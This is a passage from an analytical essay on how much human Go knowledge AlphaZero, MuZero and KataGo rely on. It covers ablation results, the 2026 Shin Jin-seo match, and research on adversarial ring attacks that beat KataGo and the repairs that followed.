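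AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, with one minute per move. DeepMind did not play AlphaZero against the 40-day version or try to match that version's amount of training. A score of 60 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points, but two equally strong programs would produce a result almost as lopsided fairly often. The match therefore shows little more than that AlphaZero was at least about as strong as the three-day AlphaGo Zero.

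It also does not show that symmetry is worthless. AlphaZero learned Go from 21 million games, more than four times as many as the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It ran half as many search simulations per move, so its training games used about twice as many simulations in total, assuming the games were equally long. Each training step also used twice as many positions. AlphaZero's additional games could have made up for the lack of the rotated and reflected copies that AlphaGo Zero used. Symmetry probably saves a program some training but does not determine how strong it can become.

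AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest traditional programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. In shogi, it beat the champion program Elmo 90 to 8, with two draws. Both opponents relied on evaluations and search techniques that people had refined over many years.

The chess and shogi results also show that convolution can work in games whose rules suit it less well than Go's do. Silver and colleagues explain that convolution suits Go particularly well because the rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points. In chess, a pawn's options depend on its rank, and a queen can act across the whole board in one move. A convolutional network, which is built from small pattern detectors, still learned to play chess better than Stockfish. However, nobody at DeepMind reported trying a network without convolution.

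DeepMind did test another structural assumption. For chess and shogi, AlphaZero represents a move as a point on the board plus a type of movement. When DeepMind used a plain list of all possible moves instead, training was slightly slower, but the final strength was almost the same.

### MuZero: no rules inside the search

AlphaZero's search still depended on a perfect simulator of the game. Many practical problems, such as controlling a robot, have no such simulator, and DeepMind next had the program learn its own. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which replaces the simulator with three learned functions.

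- The representation function turns the recent board positions into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and an estimate of the result, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

The search starts from the hidden state of the current position and explores moves by applying the dynamics function repeatedly, without working out what the board would look like. When a move would capture a group, the program doesn't remove the stones. The dynamics function has to learn the consequences of the capture, but only as far as they affect which moves are good and who will win.

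To train these functions, MuZero takes a position from one of its own games and imagines the next five moves that the players actually made. At each step it compares its predictions with what the search recommended there and with the game's result. For Go, the loss is AlphaZero's loss added up over these steps:

$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[(z_k - v_k)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}_k^\top \log \mathbf{p}_k\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

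Here $k$ counts the imagined moves, $v_k$ and $\mathbf{p}_k$ are the predictions after $k$ of them, and $z_k$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}_k$ are the result and the search probabilities for the real position at that point.

MuZero's search does without the rules in three places where AlphaZero's used them. It does not use them to calculate the position after a move. It does not exclude illegal moves inside the tree, because the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its games. It can also continue past the end of a game, where training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result.

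In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's rating when both ran 800 simulations per move, although its network had 16 residual blocks to AlphaZero's 20. MuZero also matched AlphaZero when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave both programs up to 10 seconds a move, about 100 times as long as in training, even though one would expect a learned model's errors to build up as the search goes deeper. MuZero's learned model of Go was therefore as useful for search as the rules AlphaZero used.

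Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero did this without any knowledge of the game rules, which is slightly too strong. DeepMind still supplied the following:

- the legal moves in the actual position, though not in positions further down the tree
- the real board after each real move, and the result of each finished game
- the board as a 19-by-19 grid, with each move marked at its place on the grid
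- convolution
- tree search

The first two items are what a beginner would get from playing under a referee who forbids illegal moves, removes captured stones and announces the winner. MuZero's games had to follow the rules of Go, but its search did not contain them. In chess, a little human knowledge came back through the choice of input, which depended on knowing the rules on draws. AlphaZero received counters for those rules. MuZero did not, so DeepMind gave it the last 100 positions instead of eight to provide enough information to predict draws.

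The table lists what each program used.

| Built-in element | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | At the start of training | No | No | No |
| Hand-coded features and playouts | Yes | No | No | No |
| The eight orientations of the Go board | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |
| Rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal moves in the actual position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
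| Grid-shaped input and convolution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Is what remained still human knowledge?

Marcus published his paper on innateness in January 2018, after AlphaZero and before MuZero. He listed what DeepMind had built into AlphaGo Zero and pointed out that the developers' choices depended on the game, since they used the symmetry procedure for Go but not for chess. The developers already knew Go. Ten of the AlphaGo Zero paper's 17 authors had worked on the original AlphaGo, and one was Fan Hui.

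He inferred that different kinds of problem need different built-in machinery. Board games would need tree search, language would need ways of handling sentence structure, and social situations would need some representation of what other people think. He conceded that AlphaZero's machinery might be enough for superhuman play in other two-player games with no chance or hidden information, but he expected it to work less well the further a problem was from these games.

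Defenders of DeepMind's reading can accept that all this machinery is built in but reply that it isn't knowledge of Go. Lyre considers AlphaGo Zero distinctive because it can learn further skills without any change to its basic architecture, apart from being told the rules. Silver and colleagues similarly point out that Monte Carlo tree search was introduced for Go and temporal-difference learning for checkers, yet very similar algorithms now work in robotics, industrial control and online recommendation. On this view, hand-coded rules about eyes and ladders are human knowledge of Go, while search is a general method that came out of Go research.

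AlphaZero and MuZero are evidence against Marcus on the rules and on symmetry. He wrote that DeepMind was "unlikely to achieve the same level of success" if it took out more of the built-in knowledge. AlphaZero did without the built-in symmetry and was still at least as strong as the three-day AlphaGo Zero. MuZero matched AlphaZero without using the rules in its search. Marcus had also objected that these programs could not learn the rules of a new game, and MuZero learned as much of the rules as its search needed. But it took a very large number of games to learn them, and Marcus's point was that people learn new rules quickly.

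The evidence on tree search mostly supports him. In the table of ratings, AlphaGo Zero's network is rated 3055 when it plays without search, 2,130 points below the full program and 684 below the Lee version. Even that network had learned all its moves from a search. No one at DeepMind has reported a program that reached the top level in Go without tree search in training or play, so the part of his argument about Go stands, and Sutton would not dispute it.

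Marcus and the defenders do disagree about whether tree search is specific to board games. MuZero is a better test of this than AlphaZero because DeepMind also trained it on 57 Atari video games, which have one player, show colour images instead of a board, and award points throughout the game. Marcus thought tree search was of little value for these games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100 per cent, MuZero's median score across the 57 games was 2,041 per cent, against 1,921 per cent for the best previous program, which did not search. MuZero beat that program in 42 of the games.

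Search helped MuZero less in Atari than in Go. Performance stopped improving at about 100 simulations, and the trained network played well with a single simulation, so Marcus was partly right. But search still helped MuZero learn. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Ms. Pacman by a standard method without search, and it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. That is only one game, but it suggests that search is useful during training even where the trained program can play well without it.

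Marcus had predicted that a system able to handle both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems. He was partly right, because MuZero has a learned model that neither earlier system had. But it has less built-in knowledge of any particular game than AlphaZero. In Marcus's formula for a mind or program, the innate algorithms grew while the innate knowledge shrank, as Sutton recommends.

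Lyre's phrase "without any change" is still too strong. DeepMind had to drop the symmetry before the same program could learn chess. For Atari, it used 50 simulations per move instead of 800, reduced the images to a coarser grid, gave less weight to distant rewards, and trained the network on points scored over the next ten steps instead of the final result. People chose all these settings to fit the type of problem. These adjustments are minor compared with Fotland's 30,000 lines of code for Go, but the method did not transfer without them.

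Outside DeepMind, *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2023) applied AlphaGo Zero's method to the board game Othello, using ordinary hardware and free cloud services. Its program, Olivaw, learned from scratch and became good enough to test in a live match against a former world champion. Norelli added some improvements to speed up learning, so this was not an exact copy either. Othello has a square board, two players and no hidden information, so it is well within the range of games where Marcus expected the method to work.

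Outside that range MuZero's record is uneven. It scored zero in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where human testers averaged 4,753 points, and did worse than random play in two others. Schrittwieser and colleagues also note that their method does not directly apply to games with hidden information such as poker, which Marcus had cited as a game that needs different built-in structure.

Neither side's view of convolution has been tested. AlphaZero and MuZero show that it is useful well beyond Go, as the defenders claim, but every problem they learned is laid out on a grid. Marcus points out that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, justified convolution in 1989 by arguing that a network learns real problems well only if people build in some knowledge of the task. In a 2017 debate with Marcus, LeCun denied that any of the ten kinds of innate structure on Marcus's list needed to be built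 in, including the assumption behind convolution.

Marcus also argued that having less built-in machinery is not automatically better. Animals, he argued, are born with abilities they could in principle have learned, perhaps because learning them would take too many resources or be too dangerous. AlphaZero's results fit this argument, since it did not need the symmetry of the Go board built in but played four times as many training games as the program that had it.

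## Why does KataGo, trained by self-play, still use Go knowledge?

AlphaZero's method takes so much computation that few others could repeat it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that DeepMind's main run used 5,000 tensor processing units and would have taken a single unit about 41 years. David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street and a dan-level amateur player, wrote the open-source program KataGo to learn Go with far less computation. Like AlphaZero, KataGo starts from random play and trains on games against itself, but Wu also gave it some Go knowledge. The first version of his paper reports that KataGo reached roughly professional strength after a week of training on about 30 graphics processors.

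In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that DeepMind deliberately left out improvements specific to Go to show how well the plain method worked. For a while, he says, people took this to mean that it was best not to add anything. He thinks they were wrong and that DeepMind had left many easy improvements for others to find.

### What the network receives

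KataGo's network receives the board as 18 planes of numbers. Nine hold basic information about which points are on the board, where the stones are, what the last five moves were, and which moves the rule against repetition forbids. The other nine contain facts that a Go player would notice.

- Three planes mark the strings that have one, two or three liberties.
- Four planes concern ladders. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture, in the current position and in the two before it, and one marks the moves that catch the opponent in a ladder.
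- Two planes mark the safe regions of each player, which Wu calls pass-alive. The stones there survive even if their owner passes on every turn.

The network also receives a number that depends on komi and board size. On a 19-by-19 board the two players' areas normally add up to 361, an odd number, so the margin between them is odd too. Komi of 5.5 and 6.5 therefore give the same winner, because Black needs a margin of at least 7 in both cases. With komi of 7.5, Black needs at least 9. KataGo plays with many values of komi, and with this number as an input, the network doesn't have to discover the pattern itself.

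DeepMind had dropped hand-designed Go inputs for AlphaGo Zero, which then learned ladders surprisingly late. A ladder can run across the whole board, but a convolution layer passes information only to neighbouring points, so it makes sense to give a convolutional network help with ladders.

Wu also added two small rules for the end of the game. After several passes in a row, KataGo may no longer play inside pass-alive territory, and it slightly prefers to pass when playing on would not change the score. Both save time in self-play.

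### Learning from the final board

AlphaZero learns to judge positions from a single fact about each game, who won. KataGo also learns from the final board. For every point $l$, the network predicts who will own it at the end. Let $o(l)$ be +1 if the player to move ends up owning the point and −1 if the opponent does, and let $\hat o(l)$ be the network's prediction, between −1 and +1. Wu adds this term to the training loss:

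$$-w_o \sum_{l}\left[\frac{1+o(l)}{2}\log\frac{1+\hat o(l)}{2}+\frac{1-o(l)}{2}\log\frac{1-\hat o(l)}{2}\right]$$

The constant $w_o$ sets how much the term counts. A prediction of 0.8 means a 90 per cent chance that the player to move will own the point. The point then adds 0.11 to the sum if that player ends up owning it and 2.30 if the opponent does.

The network also outputs a probability for every possible final margin. One loss term rewards it for assigning a high probability to the exact margin. Another compares cumulative probabilities, so a forecast of 6 points when the margin is 7 is penalized much less than a forecast of 30.

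Wu explains why predicting ownership helps with the example of a group that the network rates as safe but the opponent captures. If the network is trained only on the game's result, nothing identifies which part of the board caused the loss, and it may need many similar games to learn this. Training it to predict ownership as well directly corrects its judgment of the captured stones. Wu says he has no formal evidence for this account. He also suggests that whenever the quantity to learn is a sum or combination of smaller events, it helps to predict those events too.

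Many Faces of Go and the network of Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski estimated who controls each point long before KataGo did. Fotland had to write rules for this in Many Faces of Go. KataGo learns it from self-play, and the only human contribution is the decision to have it predict ownership.

A network may learn to estimate territory even without being trained to predict it. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about the open-source program Leela Zero, thought the model almost certainly calculates something close to each side's territory. If so, the extra prediction mostly makes the network learn this sooner.

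### Improvements that are not about Go

Four of Wu's other changes do not depend on the rules of Go.

KataGo varies its search effort from move to move during self-play. The network needs deep searches to learn which moves are good, but it needs many finished games to learn who is winning, and deep searches make games slow. KataGo therefore searches deeply on only some moves and learns its move probabilities from those. It plays the other moves after a quick search, so it finishes more games with the same computation.

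He also pruned the targets for the move probabilities. Self-play has to try some moves that look bad, in case the network underrates them, so KataGo gives such moves a minimum number of tries. Before training, it removes the tries made only because of this minimum, so that they do not teach the network to recommend bad moves.

Global pooling lets distant parts of the board affect each other in fewer layers. With ordinary three-by-three convolutions, information needs 18 layers to cross the board. At two or three places in the network, KataGo computes the average and maximum of each pattern detector's output over the whole board and feeds the result back to every point.

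The last change adds a prediction of the opponent's reply. Facebook's program Darkforest had done this earlier when learning from human games. KataGo does not use the prediction when it plays, and in Wu's early informal tests the change helped very little.

### How much each part saved

Wu measured the contribution of KataGo's components with ablations, training it for about two days at a time with one component missing. He rated networks from all these runs in about 147,000 games. He counted computation in evaluations by a network of 20 blocks and 256 channels, and the table gives the loss in rating after 2.5 billion of these. The factor is how many times as much training computation KataGo needed without the component to reach the same rating as the full version. It was 1.55 without the Go inputs and passing rules.

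The last column gives each part's share of the total saving on a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply can be added. Wu did not calculate these shares.

| Missing component | Elo lost | Factor | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied search effort | 87 | 1.37 | 14% |
| Pruned move targets | 53 | 1.25 | 10% |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 | 21% |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 | 12% |
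| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 | 23% |
| Go inputs and passing rules | 161 | 1.55 | 20% |

The four general improvements cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 1.37 × 1.25 × 1.60 × 1.30 = 3.56, and the two Go-related ones cut it by a factor of 1.65 × 1.55 = 2.56. Multiplying the two gives the total of about 9.1 that Wu reports. On a logarithmic scale, the general improvements account for 57 per cent of that total and the Go-related ones for 43 per cent.

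These techniques explain only part of KataGo's advantage over earlier programs. Wu estimates that it learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, and beat it in about 60 per cent of their games. (Eric Jang gives a similar figure of 40 on the Dwarkesh Podcast.) A factor of 50 is 5.64 doublings. General improvements account for 1.83 of these and Go-related ones for 1.35, which leaves 2.46 unexplained. Wu suspects that his two-day runs understate several techniques, whose effects were still growing when the runs ended, and that the rest comes from differences in infrastructure and implementation.

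The shares are also rough because multiplying the factors assumes that the techniques do not overlap, and because Wu lacked the resources for longer or more extensive ablations. Predicting the opponent's reply seemed nearly worthless in his informal tests, but its factor in the ablation was 1.30.

### Which of these parts count as Go knowledge?

KataGo's Go inputs are hand-coded knowledge, as AlphaGo's were. Wu removed them and the passing rules together, so his experiment does not show whether most of the gain came from the ladder inputs or the liberty inputs.

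Ownership and score are harder to classify as either Go knowledge or a general method. They contain no advice about how to play, and they follow from the rules for scoring. Determining the winner already requires working out who owns each point on the final board, and Wu trains the network to predict that information too. These targets are as specific to Go as its scoring rule, and would not transfer to chess, where players don't own squares at the end. But Wu's advice to predict the parts of a result applies to many problems.

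Global pooling, by contrast, is a general technique that contains no facts about Go, and image researchers use similar ones. Wu tried it early because he plays Go. In the interview he gives the example of a ko, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a single stone and have to make threats elsewhere on the board. A player in a ko needs to know what threats exist in the opposite corner.

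Go knowledge accounts for 20 per cent of the measured saving if only the inputs and passing rules count as Go knowledge, 43 per cent if ownership and score are added, and 64 per cent if global pooling is too.

KataGo also addresses Marcus's complaint that each of DeepMind's programs could play on only one board size. Wu trained a single network on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19. He placed each smaller board inside the larger grid and set everything outside it to zero after each layer. According to the first version of his paper, training on mixed sizes sped up learning slightly at the start but later reduced strength somewhat on the full board.

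### How people came back into the training

Since 2020, KataGo's developers have reintroduced human Go knowledge mainly by choosing the positions from which some self-play games start. KataGo's release note *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks for which 5 to 10 per cent of the data involved positions from human play and other outside sources. KataGo still played all the games itself, using some of these positions as starting points. Others came with a "hint", a possibly unexpected good move that the search had to examine more deeply.

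One aim of using outside data was to teach KataGo the flying dagger, a very complicated joseki associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. The developers hoped that the new networks would handle unfamiliar positions better, but the networks were not clearly stronger, and some may have been slightly weaker against earlier versions of KataGo. The developers guessed that the networks had to use some of their capacity on shapes that rarely come up when KataGo plays itself. According to a later description of KataGo, outside data is not necessary for top-level play, but it seems to help a little against some opponents and noticeably when people use the program for analysis.

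Wu had used the same approach in 2019 on a famous problem from an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. KataGo played itself from positions in the published human solutions, but according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, Wu did not tell it which moves people thought best. The starting positions came from human knowledge, and KataGo learned which moves were good through self-play. The resulting network found several important moves that people had missed. Since December 2022, according to *Positional adversarial training*, the main run has also included hand-written positions based on the attacks that exposed a weakness in KataGo.

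Some additions serve KataGo's users and have little to do with its strength. In 2024 the developers released a network trained on human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks and periods, so that KataGo could play or analyse more like a human. In a forum thread, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu offered to add a training target that would make the score estimates easier to interpret but self-play several per cent less efficient.

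### What the newest networks keep

Volunteers have supplied the computation for KataGo's main run since November 2020. By autumn 2026 they had contributed more than 106 million training games, over three times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its longer run. The biggest recent change concerns convolution, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring points matter most and which AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero all used. In July 2026 the developers released the first official version that supports transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer can relate any two points on the board in a single layer without that assumption. The developers call the new networks stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and began using them for self-play in August.

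This is better evidence about convolution than DeepMind's experiments, and it favours Sutton. A more general design overtook one with a built-in assumption about space once there were enough games to learn from. The test isn't clean, however, because convolutional networks had played most of the games in the run. The first transformers existed before self-play switched to them, so they had probably learned from those games. The developers also wrote in September that training problems had probably left the transformers weaker than they should be.

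KataGo's developers have kept its predictions of territory and score, which they still list among its main abilities. Their announcements of the transformer networks mention no change to the liberty, ladder and safe-region inputs.

### The match against Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He had said beforehand that it was impossible to beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). The Korea Baduk Association organised the match for the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the handicap was worth about 18 points and that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

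| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin was ahead in the first game, with a winning probability that briefly passed 99 per cent, until he made a mistake in a corner. In the second game KataGo chose a long joseki of the kind that programs have introduced since AlphaGo, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error.

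Many experts had expected Shin to win one game at most, and some analysts thought he might need as many as six stones, according to The Korea Times (2026). Shin said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Three games are too few to settle whether he could, but they put the gap between the best human and a strong program closer to two stones than to six under these time limits.

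The match shows that people have learned from Go programs. Shin had studied KataGo for months, and the professional Park Jung-sang said that without ten years of learning from AI, a human would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. The match is not evidence for or against built-in knowledge, because no version of KataGo without it played.

### A discount or a lasting advantage?

A supporter of Sutton can argue that KataGo's Go knowledge saves computation and that cheaper hardware will make it unnecessary. Wu writes that AlphaZero and its imitators proved such knowledge "not strictly necessary" for superhuman strength, given enough computing resources. The saving is also small. If the price of computation halves every two years, the factor of 1.55 saved by the Go inputs equals about 15 months of falling prices, and the saving from the two Go-related parts together equals about two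 years and eight months. On the same assumption, the saving from the patterns in MoGo's playouts equaled about eleven years, although those patterns saved computation during play, while KataGo's inputs save it during training.

The other reading is that the advantage of Go knowledge lasts as long as computation is limited, unless the benefit shrinks with scale. Wu's ablations show that hand-coded inputs still helped a program that had already learned to play from scratch at scale, so the knowledge was not "irrelevant, or worse" for KataGo at that stage of training.

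It is much less clear whether the benefit shrinks later in training. In the first version of his paper, Wu estimated that KataGo needed 30 to 100 times less self-play computation than Leela Zero to reach amateur levels, but only about 5 times less to reach professional strength. This drop may not mean that the advantage fades, because bugs slowed the first part of Leela Zero's training and so inflated the early gap. In the later version, after a longer run, Wu estimated the reduction at about a factor of 10. These figures also measure all of KataGo's improvements together. Wu warned that some of his techniques might have to be changed or phased out late in a long run, and the published ablations of the Go inputs stop after two days.

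As with MoGo's patterns, ratings alone cannot answer this question. At the point where Wu compared the runs, 1.55 times as much computation was worth 161 Elo points, or about 255 per doubling. If a doubling adds only 50 points later in training, the same factor will be worth about 32, but it will still save a developer about a third of the computing bill.

That saving was decisive for Wu, who had about 30 graphics processors when DeepMind had thousands of chips. Choosing what the program trains on can also help someone with little computing power. In 2023 a KataGo network was trained for a few months on a couple of graphics processors, using only 9-by-9 positions, many of which the main networks had misjudged. In 2025 KataGo's *Extra Networks* described it as probably one of the strongest networks for that board, even compared with newer ones. It started from a main network that had received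 far more training, and it no longer plays well on other board sizes.

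## Has learning at scale missed things that human players know?

Wu gave KataGo hand-coded ladder inputs to save training computation. Human knowledge might do more than that, because self-play programs have kept making some mistakes even after tens of millions of games, including mistakes that a person who has played for a few months would avoid.

### Ladders

Beginners learn ladders in their first lessons. They follow the diagonal across the board by eye and check whether it meets a friendly stone. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only after much subtler concepts. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, studied this more closely using their own reimplementation of AlphaZero, trained on about 20 million self-play games. They took 100 games with ladders from a server where an early version of the program was playing, extracted the decisive position from each, and counted how often successive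 networks chose the wrong move.

The rate of ladder mistakes went up and down throughout training, and even late networks still made them. Searching with 6,400 simulations per move instead of 1,600 reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. Tian and colleagues concluded that the program "never fully mastered" ladders. They suspect that convolution suits ladders badly and that the network memorises particular situations instead, but they did not train a network of another design to check this. Their test positions were difficult cases, so the results do not show how often the program misplayed ladders in ordinary games.

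*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) used a much larger set of 1,655,000 ladders, half of them ending in escape, from games on the Tygem server. The researchers trained a small extra network to predict each ladder's outcome from the main network's internal numbers, which works only if those numbers contain the information. They too found that programs like AlphaZero struggle to recognise ladders fully.

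A ladder leaves both players almost no choice, but a search has to follow it for dozens of moves, nearly to its end, to learn the result. A few lines of code can play out the forced moves and give the exact answer, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes KataGo's ladder inputs as having solved the problem. Training on 20 million games had not solved it for ELF OpenGo. Even so, an early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In some of those games its estimate of its own chances dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals could not hold on to the advantage.

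### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses that, unlike ladders, nobody knew about. They trained an adversary program in games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

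The first weakness the adversary found was almost a technicality. KataGo without search would pass too early, while the adversary was ahead under the Tromp–Taylor scoring that KataGo had trained with. The adversary then passed too, and won 99.9 per cent of its games this way after training with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-coded rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own safe territory, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. But the rule also forced KataGo to play in a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, where the right move is often to pass. Another adversary learned to exploit that.

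The researchers then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule. It found a far more serious weakness, and its attack also worked with the rule switched off. The table gives KataGo's search in visits, where one visit is one simulation in the tree search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | On | 1,048 | 100% |
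| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is stronger than any human from about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo, and an earlier version trained with 7.6 per cent won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

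The adversary plays Go badly. On the online server KGS it had a rank of about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it. Yet its score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, which would make it by far the strongest player in the world. This is a problem for Elo ratings, which assume that strength is a single number. The pools behind the ratings of AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and KataGo included no opponent of this kind.

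### The ring

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a ring. Suppose KataGo plays Black. White places a few stones in one quarter of the board, typically a small square of four that looks dead. Black surrounds them, as any player would, and Black's stones join into a ring with the white stones inside. Over the next hundred moves or so, White builds a wall around the outside. The ring is then shut in on both sides and will die unless it can make two eyes, break through the wall or capture something.

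A person sees this coming and, for most of the game, has plenty of time to connect the ring to safety. KataGo does not respond to the threat, and its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the end, sometimes until one move before White captures the ring. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved the group as late as move 188. It played elsewhere, and the remaining 109 moves did not change the outcome.

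Wu thinks the network counts liberties wrongly in groups that form a ring. Information spreads through the network from each stone to the neighbouring stones. This works in a group shaped like a tree, whose branches never meet again. In a ring, the information can travel round to where it began, and the network cannot detect that it has already counted those liberties. If it counts a ring's eight liberties twice, it will treat the ring as having sixteen, and it will evaluate a race that Black is losing by several moves as an easy win for Black.

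Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They took positions with a ring and broke the ring by swapping the colours of a stone or two, which left the score, the best moves and the number of liberties the same or nearly so. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. So the ring itself causes the misjudgment, whether or not double counting is the exact mechanism. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, argues that double counting is probably not the full explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside.

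KataGo's hand-coded liberty inputs do not prevent the mistake, because they count only up to three liberties and a ring can be lost well before it has that few. In one game, the ring was captured nearly 40 moves after it could no longer escape.

More search helps KataGo avoid some losing moves, but not all. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the losing move against an earlier adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The finished adversary sets traps that take more search to avoid. In five positions from its wins over KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

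### Kellin Pelrine and the other programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at settings the researchers consider superhuman. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat programs at that level, and the adversary was a 17-kyu program whose search was predicting the moves of a different opponent.

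Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played the strategy himself without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available there, a version of KataGo run by someone unconnected with the research. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, whereas Shin Jin-seo, a far better player, received two stones from KataGo in their 2026 match. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported the 14 wins. Other people later used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a program by the Chinese company Tencent.

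### The repairs

From December 2022, Wu had eight in every 10,000 of KataGo's self-play games start from positions with rings. He had spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties, but KataGo still had to learn how to play them from its own games. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 it lost all 400 games against the newest network with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as its original training. It won 47 per cent of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

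In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued the contest and tried two other repairs. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Repair | Human Go knowledge added | Attack that existed before | Attack trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | A hand-coded rule | Lost all 1,000 games | Won 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
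| Self-play from ring positions, to May 2023 | Positions that people chose | Lost all 400 games | Won 47% at 4,096 visits |
| The same, to May 2024 | More such positions | Not comparable | Won 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | None | Won a few per cent | Won 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Transformer instead of convolution | None | Won 2.5% at 512 visits | Won 78% at 65,536 visits |

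The win rates in the last column are not a ranking, since each attack had a different amount of training.

In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18 per cent of KataGo's training games in each round, and the rest were ordinary self-play. The method requires no knowledge of Go. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, but the last new one, trained with about a quarter of KataGo's computation, still won 42 per cent of games against it at high search. Another adversary, started separately and trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computation, won 81 per cent against KataGo at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence had increased the computation needed for a successful attack. KataGo's training against the adversaries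 may also have been too short, because the search for new attacks took 18 times as much computation.

All the adversaries in these rounds attacked rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside. People hardly notice these differences and find every variation about equally easy to defend against. Learning to defend against one variation did not reliably help KataGo defend against the next.

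Wu suspected that convolution leads a network to learn a local method of checking whether a group is alive, which then fails on large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer entirely on its own self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost to ring attacks, so convolution is not the cause, or at least not the only one. The transformer was trained with about a twenty-eighth of the compute used for the KataGo version that Wang and colleagues attacked, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would do better. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that KataGo's own switch to transformers in 2026 will be enough by itself to fix the weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists ladders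 and these attacks among the remaining imperfections of AlphaZero-style programs, but it relies on the earlier experiments rather than new tests.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself is the problem. The same network plays both sides, so if it rates rings as safe, the side that could capture one will not spend dozens of moves surrounding it. The ring then survives, and the game's result seems to confirm the rating.

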